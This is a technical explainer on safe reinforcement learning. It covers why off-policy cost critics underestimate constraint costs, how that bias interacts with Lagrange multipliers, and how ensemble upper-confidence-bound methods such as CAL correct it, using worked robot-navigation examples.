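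Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to equally good places, and near zero in games, where few moves are good. The robot among hazards is a navigation task, and on open floor a slightly different steering angle barely changes the cost value. But a neural network tends to make similar errors for similar actions, so a hundred nearly identical steering angles produce much less bias than a hundred actions with independent errors would. If the estimates for left and right always had the same error, the lower one would average exactly 3.

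### How bootstrapping multiplies a small shortfall

Q-learning, the algorithm that Thrun and Schwartz analysed, has no separate actor and takes the action with the best estimated value. Applied to costs, its bootstrapping target is $c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a')$, which uses the lowest estimate for the next state. Van Hasselt explains in *Double Q-learning* that the bias in the reward version arises from using the highest estimate in place of the highest expected value. With costs, the lowest estimate replaces the lowest expected value and tends to be smaller, and each update carries that underestimate into the estimate for the previous state.

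Suppose that noise lowers the minimum by $b$ at every state, on top of any error the estimates already have. If $e$ is the average error once learning has settled, then

$$e = \gamma(e - b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = -\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $b = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimates settle 4.95 below the true values. The bias builds up backwards along the robot's path. It is $\gamma b$ one step before an accurately valued state, $\gamma b + \gamma^2 b$ two steps before, and half its final size 69 steps before.

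A bias of $-4.95$ is about twice the usual discounted limit of 2.5. Little noise is needed to produce it. With ten equally costly actions, a standard deviation of only about 0.03 gives a shortfall of 0.05. The bias also depends strongly on the discount factor, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the same shortfall would lead to a bias of $-0.45$.

A bias this large can produce impossible estimates. A state with a true cost value of 1 would be estimated at $-3.95$, although a sum of costs is never negative. Thrun and Schwartz saw the equivalent for rewards when a simulated robot learned to drive past an obstacle to a goal worth 1. With one kind of network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, even though no true value could be above 1. With their most successful approximation method, learning failed completely at $\gamma = 0.98$, the highest discount factor they tried.

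The figure of $-4.95$ still describes an extreme case. It assumes that:

- the actions are close enough in cost for noise to lower the minimum by the same amount at every state;
- each update meets fresh noise, unrelated to errors already in the estimates;
- the agent minimises cost and ignores reward;
- more data never averages the noise away.

The last assumption fails for an agent that stores a separate estimate for each state and action and gradually reduces its step size, because the noise in its estimates shrinks towards zero. A network of fixed size usually keeps some error. Thrun and Schwartz also assumed uniformly distributed errors and an environment without randomness, among other things, but suspected that the effect extends beyond these assumptions. Their experiments violated several of them and still showed the effect.

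### The mirror image in reward estimates

The lowest of a set of numbers is minus the highest of their negatives, so the whole argument also works for rewards with the signs reversed:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q_R(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a Q_R(s,a).$$

With two equally rewarding actions, the higher estimate is too high by $0.56\sigma$ on average, and bootstrapping raises values by $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. A constrained agent's reward critic can overestimate the return from a shortcut through a hazard while its cost critic underestimates the shortcut's cost.

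Most of the early work concerned rewards. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) tested the off-policy algorithm DDPG on two simulated bodies, the Hopper and the two-legged Walker. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared this average with the discounted rewards the policy earned over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were clearly too high for both bodies. To counter this, their TD3 algorithm trains two reward critics and uses the lower estimate. The natural counterpart for costs is to use the higher of two estimates.

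### From a list of actions to a gradient step

The robot's driving force and steering angle can take any value in a range, so there is no list of actions to search. Instead, each update shifts the actor's weights in the direction that improves the critic's estimate fastest. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that such an update can also bias the estimates, and Gao and colleagues adapted this argument to costs.

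Take an agent that is over its limit and is trying only to reduce cost. From its current policy, imagine two updates of the same small size. The first follows the critic and leads to a policy $\hat\pi$. The second follows the true cost value, which the agent does not know, and leads to a policy $\pi^\circ$. Averaging over the states that the current policy visits, three inequalities hold:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_C(s,\hat\pi(s))\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_C(s,\pi^\circ(s))\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s,\pi^\circ(s))\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s,\hat\pi(s))\big].$$

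1. The first holds because $\hat\pi$ moved in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest.
2. The second is an assumption: at $\pi^\circ$, the critic's estimates are on average no higher than the true values.
3. The third holds because $\pi^\circ$ moved in the direction that lowers the true cost fastest.

The critic underestimates the cost of the policy that the agent adopts. Suppose an update based on the true cost would lower the cost from 3.0 to 2.8, and the critic would correctly estimate the new policy's cost at 2.8. An update based on the critic's estimate might instead produce a policy with an estimated cost of 2.7 and a true cost of 2.9. The estimate is then 0.2 too low after a single update.

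The step has to be small because a gradient is accurate only near the current policy. The two steps also have to be the same size, or one policy could do better just by moving further. Without equal step sizes, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter condition that the critic is right on average along the whole path from the current policy towards $\pi^\circ$.

The assumption about the critic is the weak point of the argument, because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gao and colleagues justify it by the noise that function approximation always brings, but noise with a mean of zero does not by itself make estimates low. If the critic started out 0.5 too high, it could still be too high after the update. What the first and third inequalities establish on their own is weaker:

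$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_C(s,\hat\pi(s)) - Q_C(s,\hat\pi(s))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q_C(s,\pi^\circ(s)) - Q_C(s,\pi^\circ(s))\big].$$

When the agent adopts the policy with the lowest estimated cost, the critic's error (estimated minus true cost) is never higher at that policy than at the policy with the lowest true cost. Minimising estimated cost therefore pushes the bias downwards, but whether the bias ends up negative also depends on where it started, so it has to be measured.

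Another experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues supports the idea that the actor and critic produce the problem together, with the actor exploiting noise in the critic. They trained a reward critic on the Hopper task, using bootstrapping targets from either the latest critic or a slowly updated copy. With a fixed policy, the estimates settled at similar values in both cases. When the policy also learned from the critic, the estimates based on the latest critic diverged wildly.

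The argument applies best to off-policy methods. An on-policy cost critic learns from episodes the current policy has just generated, so an estimate that is too low is soon checked against new data. An off-policy critic must also estimate the cost of actions that may be rare in the replay buffer. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the greater noise, and therefore the greater underestimation, in off-policy methods to this mismatch between old data and the current policy.

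### Why the weight on cost matters

A constrained agent usually weighs cost against reward. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, it favours actions with a high value of $\hat Q_R - \lambda \hat Q_C$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the cost estimates don't affect its choice, so it has no tendency to pick actions whose estimated costs are too low. Wu and colleagues therefore derive the bias for a multiplier above zero, and Gao and colleagues derive it for an agent that is violating its constraint.

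For a list of actions that are equally good overall, the size of the effect has an exact formula. Let the errors be independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ for reward and $\sigma_C$ for cost, and let $m_n$ be the number from before: 0.56 for two actions, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten. The average error in the cost estimate of the chosen action is

$$-\,m_n\,\sigma_C\,\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_C^2}}.$$

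The fraction is the share of the noise in the combined score that comes from cost, measured in standard deviations. With ten actions and equally noisy critics, the formula gives these values:

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | Average error in the chosen action's cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | $-0.69\,\sigma_C$ |
| 1 | $-1.09\,\sigma_C$ |
| 2 | $-1.38\,\sigma_C$ |
| very large | $-1.54\,\sigma_C$ |

If the reward critic is ten times as noisy as the cost critic, the error at $\lambda = 2$ shrinks to $-0.30\,\sigma_C$, because the choice of action then depends mostly on reward errors.

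The bias is thus strongest during a constraint violation, when accurate cost estimates matter most. The multiplier rises and gives cost estimates more weight, so the agent chooses actions whose costs are increasingly underestimated. CPO can switch from updates that ignore cost to recovery steps that minimise cost alone. Once the multiplier falls again, the agent favours low cost estimates less, but bootstrapping may already have spread the underestimates to other states.

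### Why a limit is less forgiving than a ranking

Suppose the robot has a multiplier of 2 and two routes to the goal. The shortcut has a reward value of 12 and a cost value of 4, so its score is $12 - 2 \times 4 = 4$. The detour has a reward value of 9 and a cost value of 2, so its score is 5 and the robot takes it.

If the reward critic overestimates both routes by 8, the scores become 12 for the shortcut and 13 for the detour, and the robot still takes the detour. Wu and colleagues make the general point that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still improve the policy, as long as they rank the actions correctly. If the cost critic underestimates both routes by 1, the scores are 6 and 7, and the robot still takes the detour. But if it underestimates only the shortcut, the scores are 6 and 5, and the robot drives through the hazard.

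An error that is the same for every action therefore doesn't change which action is chosen, whether the values are costs or rewards. But Thrun and Schwartz proved that overestimation can put reward values in the wrong order if it accumulates along a path, which is why Q-learning failed in their robot task at a high discount factor.

The agent also has to compare the cost with a limit, which requires the actual number and not just the order of the actions. An error of $-1$ in every cost estimate didn't affect the choice of route, but it makes a policy with a discounted cost of 3 appear to have a cost of 2, safely below a limit of 2.5.

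### When the critic drives the multiplier

The usual off-policy multiplier update compares the limit with the critic's estimate of the policy's cost, $\hat J_C$, instead of a measured cost. While $\lambda$ is above zero, it stops changing only when $\hat J_C = d$. With an estimation bias of $\beta$, so that $\hat J_C = J_C + \beta$, the true cost at that point is

$$J_C = d - \beta.$$

If the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode and the cost estimate has a bias of $-8$, training settles at a true cost of 33. The multiplier is stable and the estimated cost is exactly 25, so nothing inside the algorithm indicates a violation. Over 10,000 episodes, the robot spends 80,000 more steps in hazards than the limit allows. A bias of $+8$ would hold the true cost at 17 and make the robot too cautious.

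The bias also changes how the agent gets there. With $K_I = 0.01$, as in the earlier example, the multiplier moves as follows:

| True cost | Estimated cost | Correct change in $\lambda$ | Actual change in $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | +0.35 | +0.27 |
| 33 | 25 | +0.08 | 0 |
| 30 | 22 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 12 | −0.05 | −0.13 |

At a true cost of 60, the multiplier rises too slowly, taking eight updates to reach 2 instead of six. At true costs between 25 and 33, it falls when it should rise. For example, a robot with a true cost of 30 is violating its limit, but the estimate of 22 lowers the penalty and makes shortcuts more attractive. At true costs below 25, the multiplier should fall, but it falls too fast.

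A bias of $-8$ unsafe steps is only about $-0.8$ in the discounted units that a critic uses. The extreme bias of $-4.95$ in those units corresponds to nearly 50 evenly spread unsafe steps per episode, and training could then settle at a cost of about 75, three times the limit.

Better control of the multiplier does not remove the problem. A PID controller damps oscillations, but its integral part keeps adjusting the multiplier until the estimated cost equals the limit, so the true cost still settles at 33. Its derivative part can't correct this because it responds to changes in the estimated cost, which a constant bias does not affect. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) combines an off-policy algorithm with a PID multiplier that responds to a moving average of cost estimates from small batches of data. Averaging smooths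 out random errors, but if every estimate is 8 too low, the average is also 8 too low.

Methods that measure cost from fresh episodes avoid this error. At a measured cost of 33, their multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit of 25. Errors in the critic can still distort the actor's updates by making dangerous actions look safe, so the agent may take longer or give up more reward to reach the limit. It may never reach it if lowering the estimated cost no longer lowers the true cost. Gao and colleagues studied underestimation in CPO and the PID method, which both normally start from measured costs, so in these methods the bias must cause violations mainly through the actor's updates.

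CPO also uses the critic to predict how an update will change the cost. A critic error that is the same for every state and action mostly cancels out of the cost advantages used in that prediction. But CPO multiplies the average advantage by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, an average that is 0.005 too low makes the predicted discounted cost 0.5 too low, or about five unsafe steps per episode. CPO can then accept an update that raises a robot's cost from 25 to 30. The excess appears in the data only after the robot has driven the next batch of episodes.

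## How large the bias is and what else causes it

Taking the lowest of several noisy estimates pushes cost estimates down, but we can't tell from this alone how far they fall or whether they end up below the true cost. Three groups of researchers have measured the error during training, and all found underestimation. Some of the critics they measured never take a minimum, which suggests that other causes contribute.

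### Measuring the bias

In a simulator, researchers can check a cost critic against the truth:

1. Freeze the current policy.
2. Run it for many episodes and add up the discounted costs of each.
3. Average these sums to get the true cost value, apart from sampling error.
4. Subtract this average from the critic's estimate.

Repeating the check during training gives a bias curve, which is below zero wherever the critic underestimates.

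Averaging over more episodes makes the cost estimate more precise. If the discounted cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5, the average has a standard error of 0.5 over 100 episodes and 0.16 over 1,000. One unsafe step usually corresponds to about 0.1 of discounted cost, so the standard error is equivalent to five unsafe steps per episode with 100 episodes and under two with 1,000.

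The check must also use the policy that the critic evaluates, including its randomness. If researchers remove the randomness and this makes the robot safer, the measured "true" cost is too low and hides some of the underestimation.

An average can hide errors too. Suppose a critic's value estimates are 0.2 too high in the 90% of states on open floor and 1.8 too low in the 10% near hazards. Its average bias is zero, but its largest errors are near hazards, where mistakes are most dangerous.

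### What the measurements found

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. On two tasks, they compared the critic's cost estimates with the average cost over 100 episodes. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit. Gao and colleagues averaged 1,000 episodes to get each true value and found that CPO and the PID Lagrangian method consistently underestimated cost during training in several environments.

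Li and colleagues compared five off-policy algorithms on five navigation tasks, checking the value estimates against recorded evaluation episodes. Early in training, the estimates were too low and the agents exceeded their limits. Later, the bias approached zero for their own algorithm, COX-Q, while the other four became too cautious or remained unstable.

All three papers plot the bias without stating its size in the text, and their plots use different scales. With a discount factor of 0.975, the navigation limit that Li and colleagues set corresponds to a cost value of 1.0. An error of −0.5 would be half of that limit, but only a fifth of the usual limit of 2.5. The same error is more serious when the limit is low, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) attributes the poor results of Lagrangian methods at low limits to inaccurate critics.

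In one extreme case, a failed run in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), the cost critic's estimate for a SAC-Lagrangian agent fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The agent's return also collapsed. Under the bootstrapping formula from the previous section, an error of −800 requires a shortfall of about 8 at every state, more than three times the usual discounted limit. Small, steady noise cannot produce that, so a feedback loop between actor and critic is more likely, as in the diverging Hopper estimates of Fujimoto and colleagues.

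The remedy was to stop the critic's estimates from going below zero. This prevents the collapse but leaves smaller errors in place, since an estimate of 1 for a true cost of 6 is still allowed and looks safe. The algorithm's multiplier followed the measured cost of real episodes, but this did not keep the critic accurate.

### Critics that never take a minimum

*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes two kinds of cost critic. One bootstraps from the lowest estimate for the next state, as Q-learning does. The other, for on-policy algorithms, averages over the actions that the current policy would choose:

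$$V_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Averaging unbiased estimates introduces no bias. SAC-Lag's critic also averages over the policy's actions, so any minimisation in SAC-Lag has to come from the actor.

The gap between theory and measurement is wider for CPO and the PID method. Gao and colleagues' derivation applies to a critic that scores individual actions. In the pseudocode for their variants of both methods, the critic scores only states, and it trains on costs from episodes that the current policy has just collected. A weaker selection effect remains because the actor favours actions that happened to have low costs in the last batch, so the next policy will probably incur higher costs than that batch suggested. The next batch corrects much of this error.

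Gao and colleagues also trained two cost critics and used the higher estimate, the counterpart of TD3's method for rewards. With the PID method on two goal tasks, this reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks, which does weaken the correction. For two equally noisy critics, the higher estimate is $0.56\sigma$ above the average if their errors are independent, but only $0.18\sigma$ above it if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Both critics may also be too low for the same reason, such as missing data, which taking the higher estimate cannot fix.

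### Where else low estimates come from

**Starting values.** A new network usually produces values near zero, and costs are never negative, so a critic tends to start too low. Suppose a robot spends 60 steps per episode in hazards, which gives a true cost value of about 6. Its critic starts at zero and bootstraps from a copy that moves towards the latest critic by 0.5% at each update, a common setting. Even if the critic fits every target perfectly, its estimate takes roughly 11,000 updates to pass the limit of 2.5. Until then, a policy that breaks the limit appears to respect it. At one update per step, that takes about eleven episodes, so low starting values can explain early violations but not ones that persist for thousands of episodes.

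A critic's estimates also lag when the policy changes. If the true cost value rises by 0.5 per batch and the critic closes half the gap each time, its estimate ends up 1.0 too low, or about ten unsafe steps per episode. When costs fall at the same rate, the estimate is 1.0 too high. Lag alone therefore cannot explain underestimation that continues while costs are falling.

In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, the SAC-Lagrangian agent needed a much lower learning rate for the actor (0.000005) than for the critic (0.001) on goal tasks. Raising the actor's rate to 0.0003 reduced the return on PointGoal1 to about zero. A critic that could not keep up with the actor could explain this, but the test measured return, not bias.

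Wu and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step on the Hopper and on a button-pressing task. For the existing off-policy algorithms, more training on the same data increased reward but did not improve constraint satisfaction. This suggests that the main problem is a lack of informative data rather than slow learning, though extra updates also give the actor more opportunities to exploit the critic's errors.

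*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), which concerns learning from a fixed dataset, explains that sparse costs are hard to learn because a cost that appears only at the moment of failure gives the critic little information about the states that led to the failure.

Suppose a narrow route carries a 1% risk of getting stuck in a hazard for 50 steps. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.5. After 50 trips, there is a 61% chance that no accident has happened, which gives an estimated cost of zero. One accident in those trips gives an estimate of 1.0. These errors average out over all possible histories, but the agent avoids the route after an accident and keeps using it if there hasn't been one. With two such routes, each tried 50 times, there is an 84% chance that at least one has had no accidents, and the agent will prefer that one. The estimates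 for the routes it actually uses are therefore usually too low. This is the same selection effect as before, but it comes from the agent's choice of routes and can occur without a minimum in the critic's target.

Two observations support this explanation. Wu and colleagues corrected underestimation by training several critics and raising the estimate when they disagreed. The corrected estimates were too high from early on in the Hopper task, but not in a button task. The researchers attribute the difference to sparse costs. The five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested on navigation all had a way to make cost estimates more cautious, but early underestimation still occurred. If none of the critics has data about an accident, they may all agree on an estimate that is too low.

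**Old data.** Off-policy multiplier updates usually average cost estimates over the whole replay buffer, including states from older policies. Suppose half of the buffer comes from an early policy that stayed on open floor, where the current policy's cost value is 1, and the other half comes from the current routes, where it is 4. Even a perfect critic would give an average of 2.5, exactly at the limit, while the robot incurs about 40 unsafe steps per episode. If the older policies had visited more dangerous states than the current one does, the average would be too high.

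**Limited network capacity.** Small networks tend to smooth over sharp changes in cost, such as the one at the edge of a hazard, so their estimates tend to be too low just inside the edge and too high just outside it. The average bias may be close to zero, but the underestimates are inside the hazard, where the danger is greater.

### A discounted estimate and an undiscounted limit

The conversion between episode limits and cost values is exact only when costs are spread evenly, so a critic can estimate the discounted cost perfectly and still give the wrong total number of unsafe steps. The table converts a perfect critic's estimates back into episode totals, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The third column uses the estimate at the start of the episode, and the fourth uses the average estimate over all 1,000 steps.

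| When unsafe steps occur | Actual number | Implied at the start | Implied by the average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly throughout | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Evenly, but only after step 200 | 40 | 7 | 39 |
| Evenly, but only in the first 100 steps | 20 | 127 | 7 |

In the second case, the robot exceeds its limit by 15 steps, but the estimate at the start puts it well within the limit. Averaging over the whole episode nearly fixes this, but it has the opposite weakness in the third case, because the early costs enter the estimates of only the few states that come before them.

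Bias curves do not show this problem because they compare the critic's discounted estimate with the true discounted value. The measured bias can therefore be zero while the agent exceeds its episode limit.

### When measured costs set the multiplier

CPO and the PID method normally compare the limit with measured costs instead of the critic's estimates. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) did the same in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, for an off-policy agent that learns from images. They reasoned that critic bias would affect both the actor and the multiplier if the critic guided both, so they updated the multiplier with the undiscounted cost of real episodes, which also removes the discounting mismatch from that update.

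Implementations of the same method can differ in whether the critic influences the penalty. The PID variant by Gao and colleagues adds the critic's predicted change in cost to the measured cost before computing the multiplier, so its critic can influence both the actor and the penalty.

Even when the multiplier is set entirely from measured violations, a biased critic can mislead the actor about which action is safer. Suppose a robot can drive towards a hazard or keep clear, and driving towards it truly adds 1.5 to future cost. The critic's estimate is accurate on open floor but 2 too low near the hazard. If the actor compares actions using the estimate for the next state, the error is $0.99 \times (-2) = -1.98$, so driving towards the hazard appears to reduce future cost by 0.48. The measured violations then raise the multiplier, which makes the actor favour this dangerous action even more.

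On-policy methods are less exposed to this error because they usually combine critic estimates with costs recorded over several steps. Gao and colleagues used a setting of 0.95, which gives only 5% of the weight to the comparison based on the next state's estimate. The rest goes to comparisons that include two or more steps of recorded costs. If the robot hits the hazard soon after the action, those costs can outweigh the critic's error.

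*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) examines the issue for teams of agents that train mostly in a learned simulator. The method sets its multiplier using the cost of real episodes and rescales the actor's cost advantages to a standard size. This rescaling cancels the error if the simulator predicts half the true cost everywhere, but if it predicts zero cost for every action, the actor has no information about which action is safer. In the paper's example with one decision and a rare cost, violations keep raising the multiplier, but this has no effect on the actor because the predicted cost difference it multiplies is zero.

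### Does the bias cause the violations?

In the plots by Wu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, underestimation and violations occur together. This is weak evidence of causation, because early in training both the policy and the critic have had little data to learn from. The two curves are also linked by definition, since the bias is the critic's estimate minus the true cost. If a critic always outputs 2, its bias is −4 when the true cost is 6 and zero when the true cost falls to 2. Underestimation would therefore fall along with violations even if the agent ignored the critic.

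Changing only the estimator gives better evidence. When Wu and colleagues removed the upward correction from their algorithm, CAL, violations increased significantly, and on two button tasks the agent never settled within its limit. The failure to settle suggests that the uncorrected estimates were too low, because CAL uses its critic's estimate to adjust its multiplier, and an accurate estimate of the current policy's cost should eventually have brought that cost down to the limit. The increase in violations is weaker evidence, because raising even an accurate estimate makes an agent safer. There is a good case that low estimates cause lasting violations in off-policy algorithms of this kind, though old replay data and discounting may account for some of the error.

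The case is weaker for CPO and the PID method. MICE, the correction by Gao and colleagues, reduced both bias and violations, but it adds a cost near remembered hazards, which also tightens the constraint. When they replaced this added cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so the larger upward shift did not make the agent safer. A constant shift largely cancels out when an actor compares actions, so errors that differ between safe and dangerous states probably matter more in these methods than the average bias.

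Li and colleagues varied the exploration method instead. On navigation tasks, their cost-limited exploration rule performed about as well as a less restricted rule and as no added exploration. They concluded that early underestimation, not the exploration rule, was the main bottleneck when costs are sparse. The experiment supports the claim about exploration, although the two rules often behaved identically because they differ mainly when reward and cost favour conflicting directions, which happened less than 10% of the time in the first 200,000 steps. The evidence for the claim about underestimation is its timing, since no version of the experiment removed only the bias.

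An experiment by Shmueli and Shperberg shows that an agent can exceed its cost limit even when its cost estimates are good enough to meet it. On a running task with a tight limit, the adjustable multiplier rose too slowly to keep the agents within the limit. When cost and reward were weighted equally instead, with the same method of estimating cost, the agents met the limit and earned the same reward. They also met the limit when the multiplier's step size was ten times larger, but earned less reward.

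## Raising the cost estimate when several critics disagree

Using several cost critics gives an agent a rough measure of how reliable its cost estimate is, which a single critic cannot provide. Critics that start from different random weights tend to produce similar estimates where data is plentiful and different ones where it is scarce. One family of algorithms raises the cost estimate based on this disagreement to offset the underestimation.

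### The larger of two estimates

The simplest version trains two cost critics and puts the larger estimate into the bootstrapping target:

$$y = c + \gamma \max\big(Q_C^1(s',a'),\, Q_C^2(s',a')\big).$$

Raising the cost estimate mirrors TD3's correction for rewards, which lowers the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred to err on the low side for rewards because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less. By the same reasoning, it is better to err on the high side for costs.

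Gao and colleagues found that using the larger estimate leaves some underestimation, because it cannot remove an error that both critics share. If a shared error makes both estimates 1.0 too low, and the critics' separate errors are +0.2 and −0.2, the larger estimate is still 0.8 too low. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, paired critics share errors because they learn from the same replay buffer and each critic's estimates enter the other's targets. The actor adds to the problem because it searches for actions with low estimated cost. The larger estimate is low only if both critics' estimates are low, so the actor will tend to find actions whose costs both critics underestimate.

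The same rule works with more than two critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest of several estimates when its shield checks whether an action is safe, so a single low estimate cannot make a dangerous action pass the check. However, the number of critics also determines how cautious the rule is. With independent errors, going from two critics to ten nearly triples the average increase in the estimate, from $0.56\sigma$ to $1.54\sigma$.

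### Adding a multiple of the disagreement

Wu and colleagues separate the two choices. They train $E$ cost critics and use an upper confidence bound (UCB), the mean estimate plus $k$ standard deviations:

$$Q_C^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar Q_C(s,a) + k\,\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(Q_C^i(s,a)-\bar Q_C(s,a)\big)^2}.$$

Suppose four critics assess two routes, and the limit on the cost value is 2.5:

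| Route | Four estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Bound, $k=0.5$ | Bound, $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 2.04 | 2.14 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.0, 2.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.35 | 3.41 |

The two routes have the same mean cost estimate. With $k = 0.5$, both are within the limit, but the familiar one has the lower estimated cost. With $k = 2$, only the familiar one is within the limit. For two critics, the standard deviation is half the distance between the estimates, so taking the larger estimate is the same as using this bound with $k = 1$.

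Where the correction is applied also matters. If the larger estimate goes into the bootstrapping target, the increase accumulates backwards along the robot's path, just as a shortfall does. Wu and colleagues instead train each critic on its own target and add the margin only once, when the actor and the multiplier use the estimate. This avoids runaway overestimation but doesn't correct the critics themselves, so if all their estimates are too low, the margin has to make up the difference.

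### How CAL turns the bound into a penalty

Their full algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), combines the bound with a quadratic penalty. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_C^{\text{UCB}}]-d\big) - \frac{c}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_C^{\text{UCB}}]-d\big)^2,$$

where $c$ now stands for a fixed penalty strength instead of the cost of a step. If the bound is more than $\lambda/c$ below the limit, CAL drops both cost terms and the actor maximises reward alone.

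Differentiating the two cost terms with respect to the bound gives the weight that cost actually receives in the actor's update:

$$\tilde\lambda = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda - c\,(d-\mathbb{E}[Q_C^{\text{UCB}}])\big\}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $c = 10$ and $d = 10$, a bound of 10.2 gives an effective multiplier of $1 - 10 \times (-0.2) = 3$. A bound of 9.95 gives $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, and a bound of 9.9 or below gives zero. When the bound equals the limit, the quadratic term has zero slope and the effective multiplier is $\lambda$. The penalty therefore changes how the agent approaches the limit but not which policy is best there, provided that the limit restricts reward.

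After each step in the environment, CAL repeats the following updates, usually 20 times:

1. It draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer and computes the bound from all $E$ cost critics.
2. It averages the bound over the batch and computes $\tilde\lambda$.
3. The actor shifts towards actions with a high reward value and a low bound, with $\tilde\lambda$ as the weight on cost. For reward, it uses the lower of two critics.
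4. Each critic moves towards its target.
5. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the average bound is above $d$ and falls if it is below.

CAL's effective multiplier adjusts faster than an ordinary multiplier. With a step size of 0.0005, which Li and colleagues used for navigation, an excess of 0.2 raises $\lambda$ by only 0.0001 per update, so an ordinary multiplier would need 20,000 updates to go from 1 to 3. CAL's effective multiplier makes the same change immediately and drops as soon as the bound does.

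This is the proportional part of a PID controller, with $c$ in place of $K_P$. Wu and colleagues extend Platt and Barr's analysis and show that the quadratic penalty adds the matrix $c\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to the friction in the spring equation. They prove that, for a large enough $c$, a measure of how fast the policy and multiplier are changing falls steadily near a locally optimal policy. The proof treats the bound as a fixed function of the policy, but critics keep changing as they learn.

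Stooke and colleagues gave their controller measured costs, while CAL uses its critics' estimates. CAL's training therefore settles where the critics' cost bound equals the limit, whatever the true cost is.

### Why the caution should fade

A fixed safety margin would permanently reduce reward. Wu and colleagues argue that CAL's margin shrinks on its own. The quadratic penalty keeps the policy from swinging back and forth, so the robot collects data in a narrower range of situations. The critics train on many examples from that range, so their estimates converge and the standard deviation falls. The bound then drops towards the true cost, and the actor can move closer to the limit. With $k = 0.5$, a fall in disagreement from 1.0 to 0.2 cuts the margin in discounted cost from 0.5 to 0.1, or from about five unsafe steps per episode to one.

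Measurements on the Hopper and on PointButton2, a button-pressing task, fit this account. During training, the standard deviation of the critics' estimates fell towards zero and the bound approached the true cost value.

The argument assumes that critics become accurate as they come to agree. If they share part of their error, the margin can vanish while that error remains. Suppose the mean estimate is 0.5 too low and the disagreement is 1.0. With $k = 0.5$, the margin cancels the bias, and the true cost settles at the discounted limit of 2.5. If the disagreement then falls to 0.2 but the bias does not change, the margin is only 0.1 and the bound is 0.4 too low. The true cost then settles at 2.9, or about 29 unsafe steps per episode against a limit of 25.

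### CAL on benchmark tasks

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on four button-pressing tasks, a box-pushing task and four running tasks, with six random seeds for each. The off-policy baselines were:

- SAC with a PID multiplier;
- Worst-Case SAC (WCSAC), which constrains the costliest outcomes instead of the average;
- Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), which first solves for action probabilities that meet the limit and then fits the policy network to them.

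With the same small amount of data (100,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the task), CAL earned more reward than these baselines and kept closer to its cost limits. To compare costs during training, the researchers divided each run into quarters and plotted the episode costs in each quarter. CAL had fewer violations than the baselines, and in the two tasks examined most closely, its episode costs became steadier and moved closer to the limit as training went on.

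The comparison also included five on-policy methods, each run for 5 million steps. CAL matched the highest reward among them on every task except several navigation tasks, where one method got a higher reward. That method did clearly worse on the running tasks. None of the five met the limit on every task.

Some of the conditions favoured CAL. It made 20 updates per step on most tasks, while the off-policy baselines mostly kept their lower default rates. The extra updates probably don't explain its better safety, since raising the baselines' rates increased their reward without making them safer. In the running tasks, the cost was the robot's speed, which is easier for critics to learn than a rare collision, and the limit was half the speed of an unconstrained PPO agent. When Li and colleagues reran CAL with costs of 0 or 1 instead, they cut the rate to one update per step because 20 quickly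 made the agent too cautious to earn much reward.

The ablations, which change one part of the algorithm at a time, help separate the effect of the bound from that of the penalty. Wu and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 0 to 2 on Hopper and two button tasks. Higher values generally lowered both training and test cost, but values that were too high also limited reward. Setting $k = 0$ produced the lasting violations on button tasks described in the previous section. Wu and colleagues used $k = 0.5$ for every main experiment except box-pushing, where they used 0.8.

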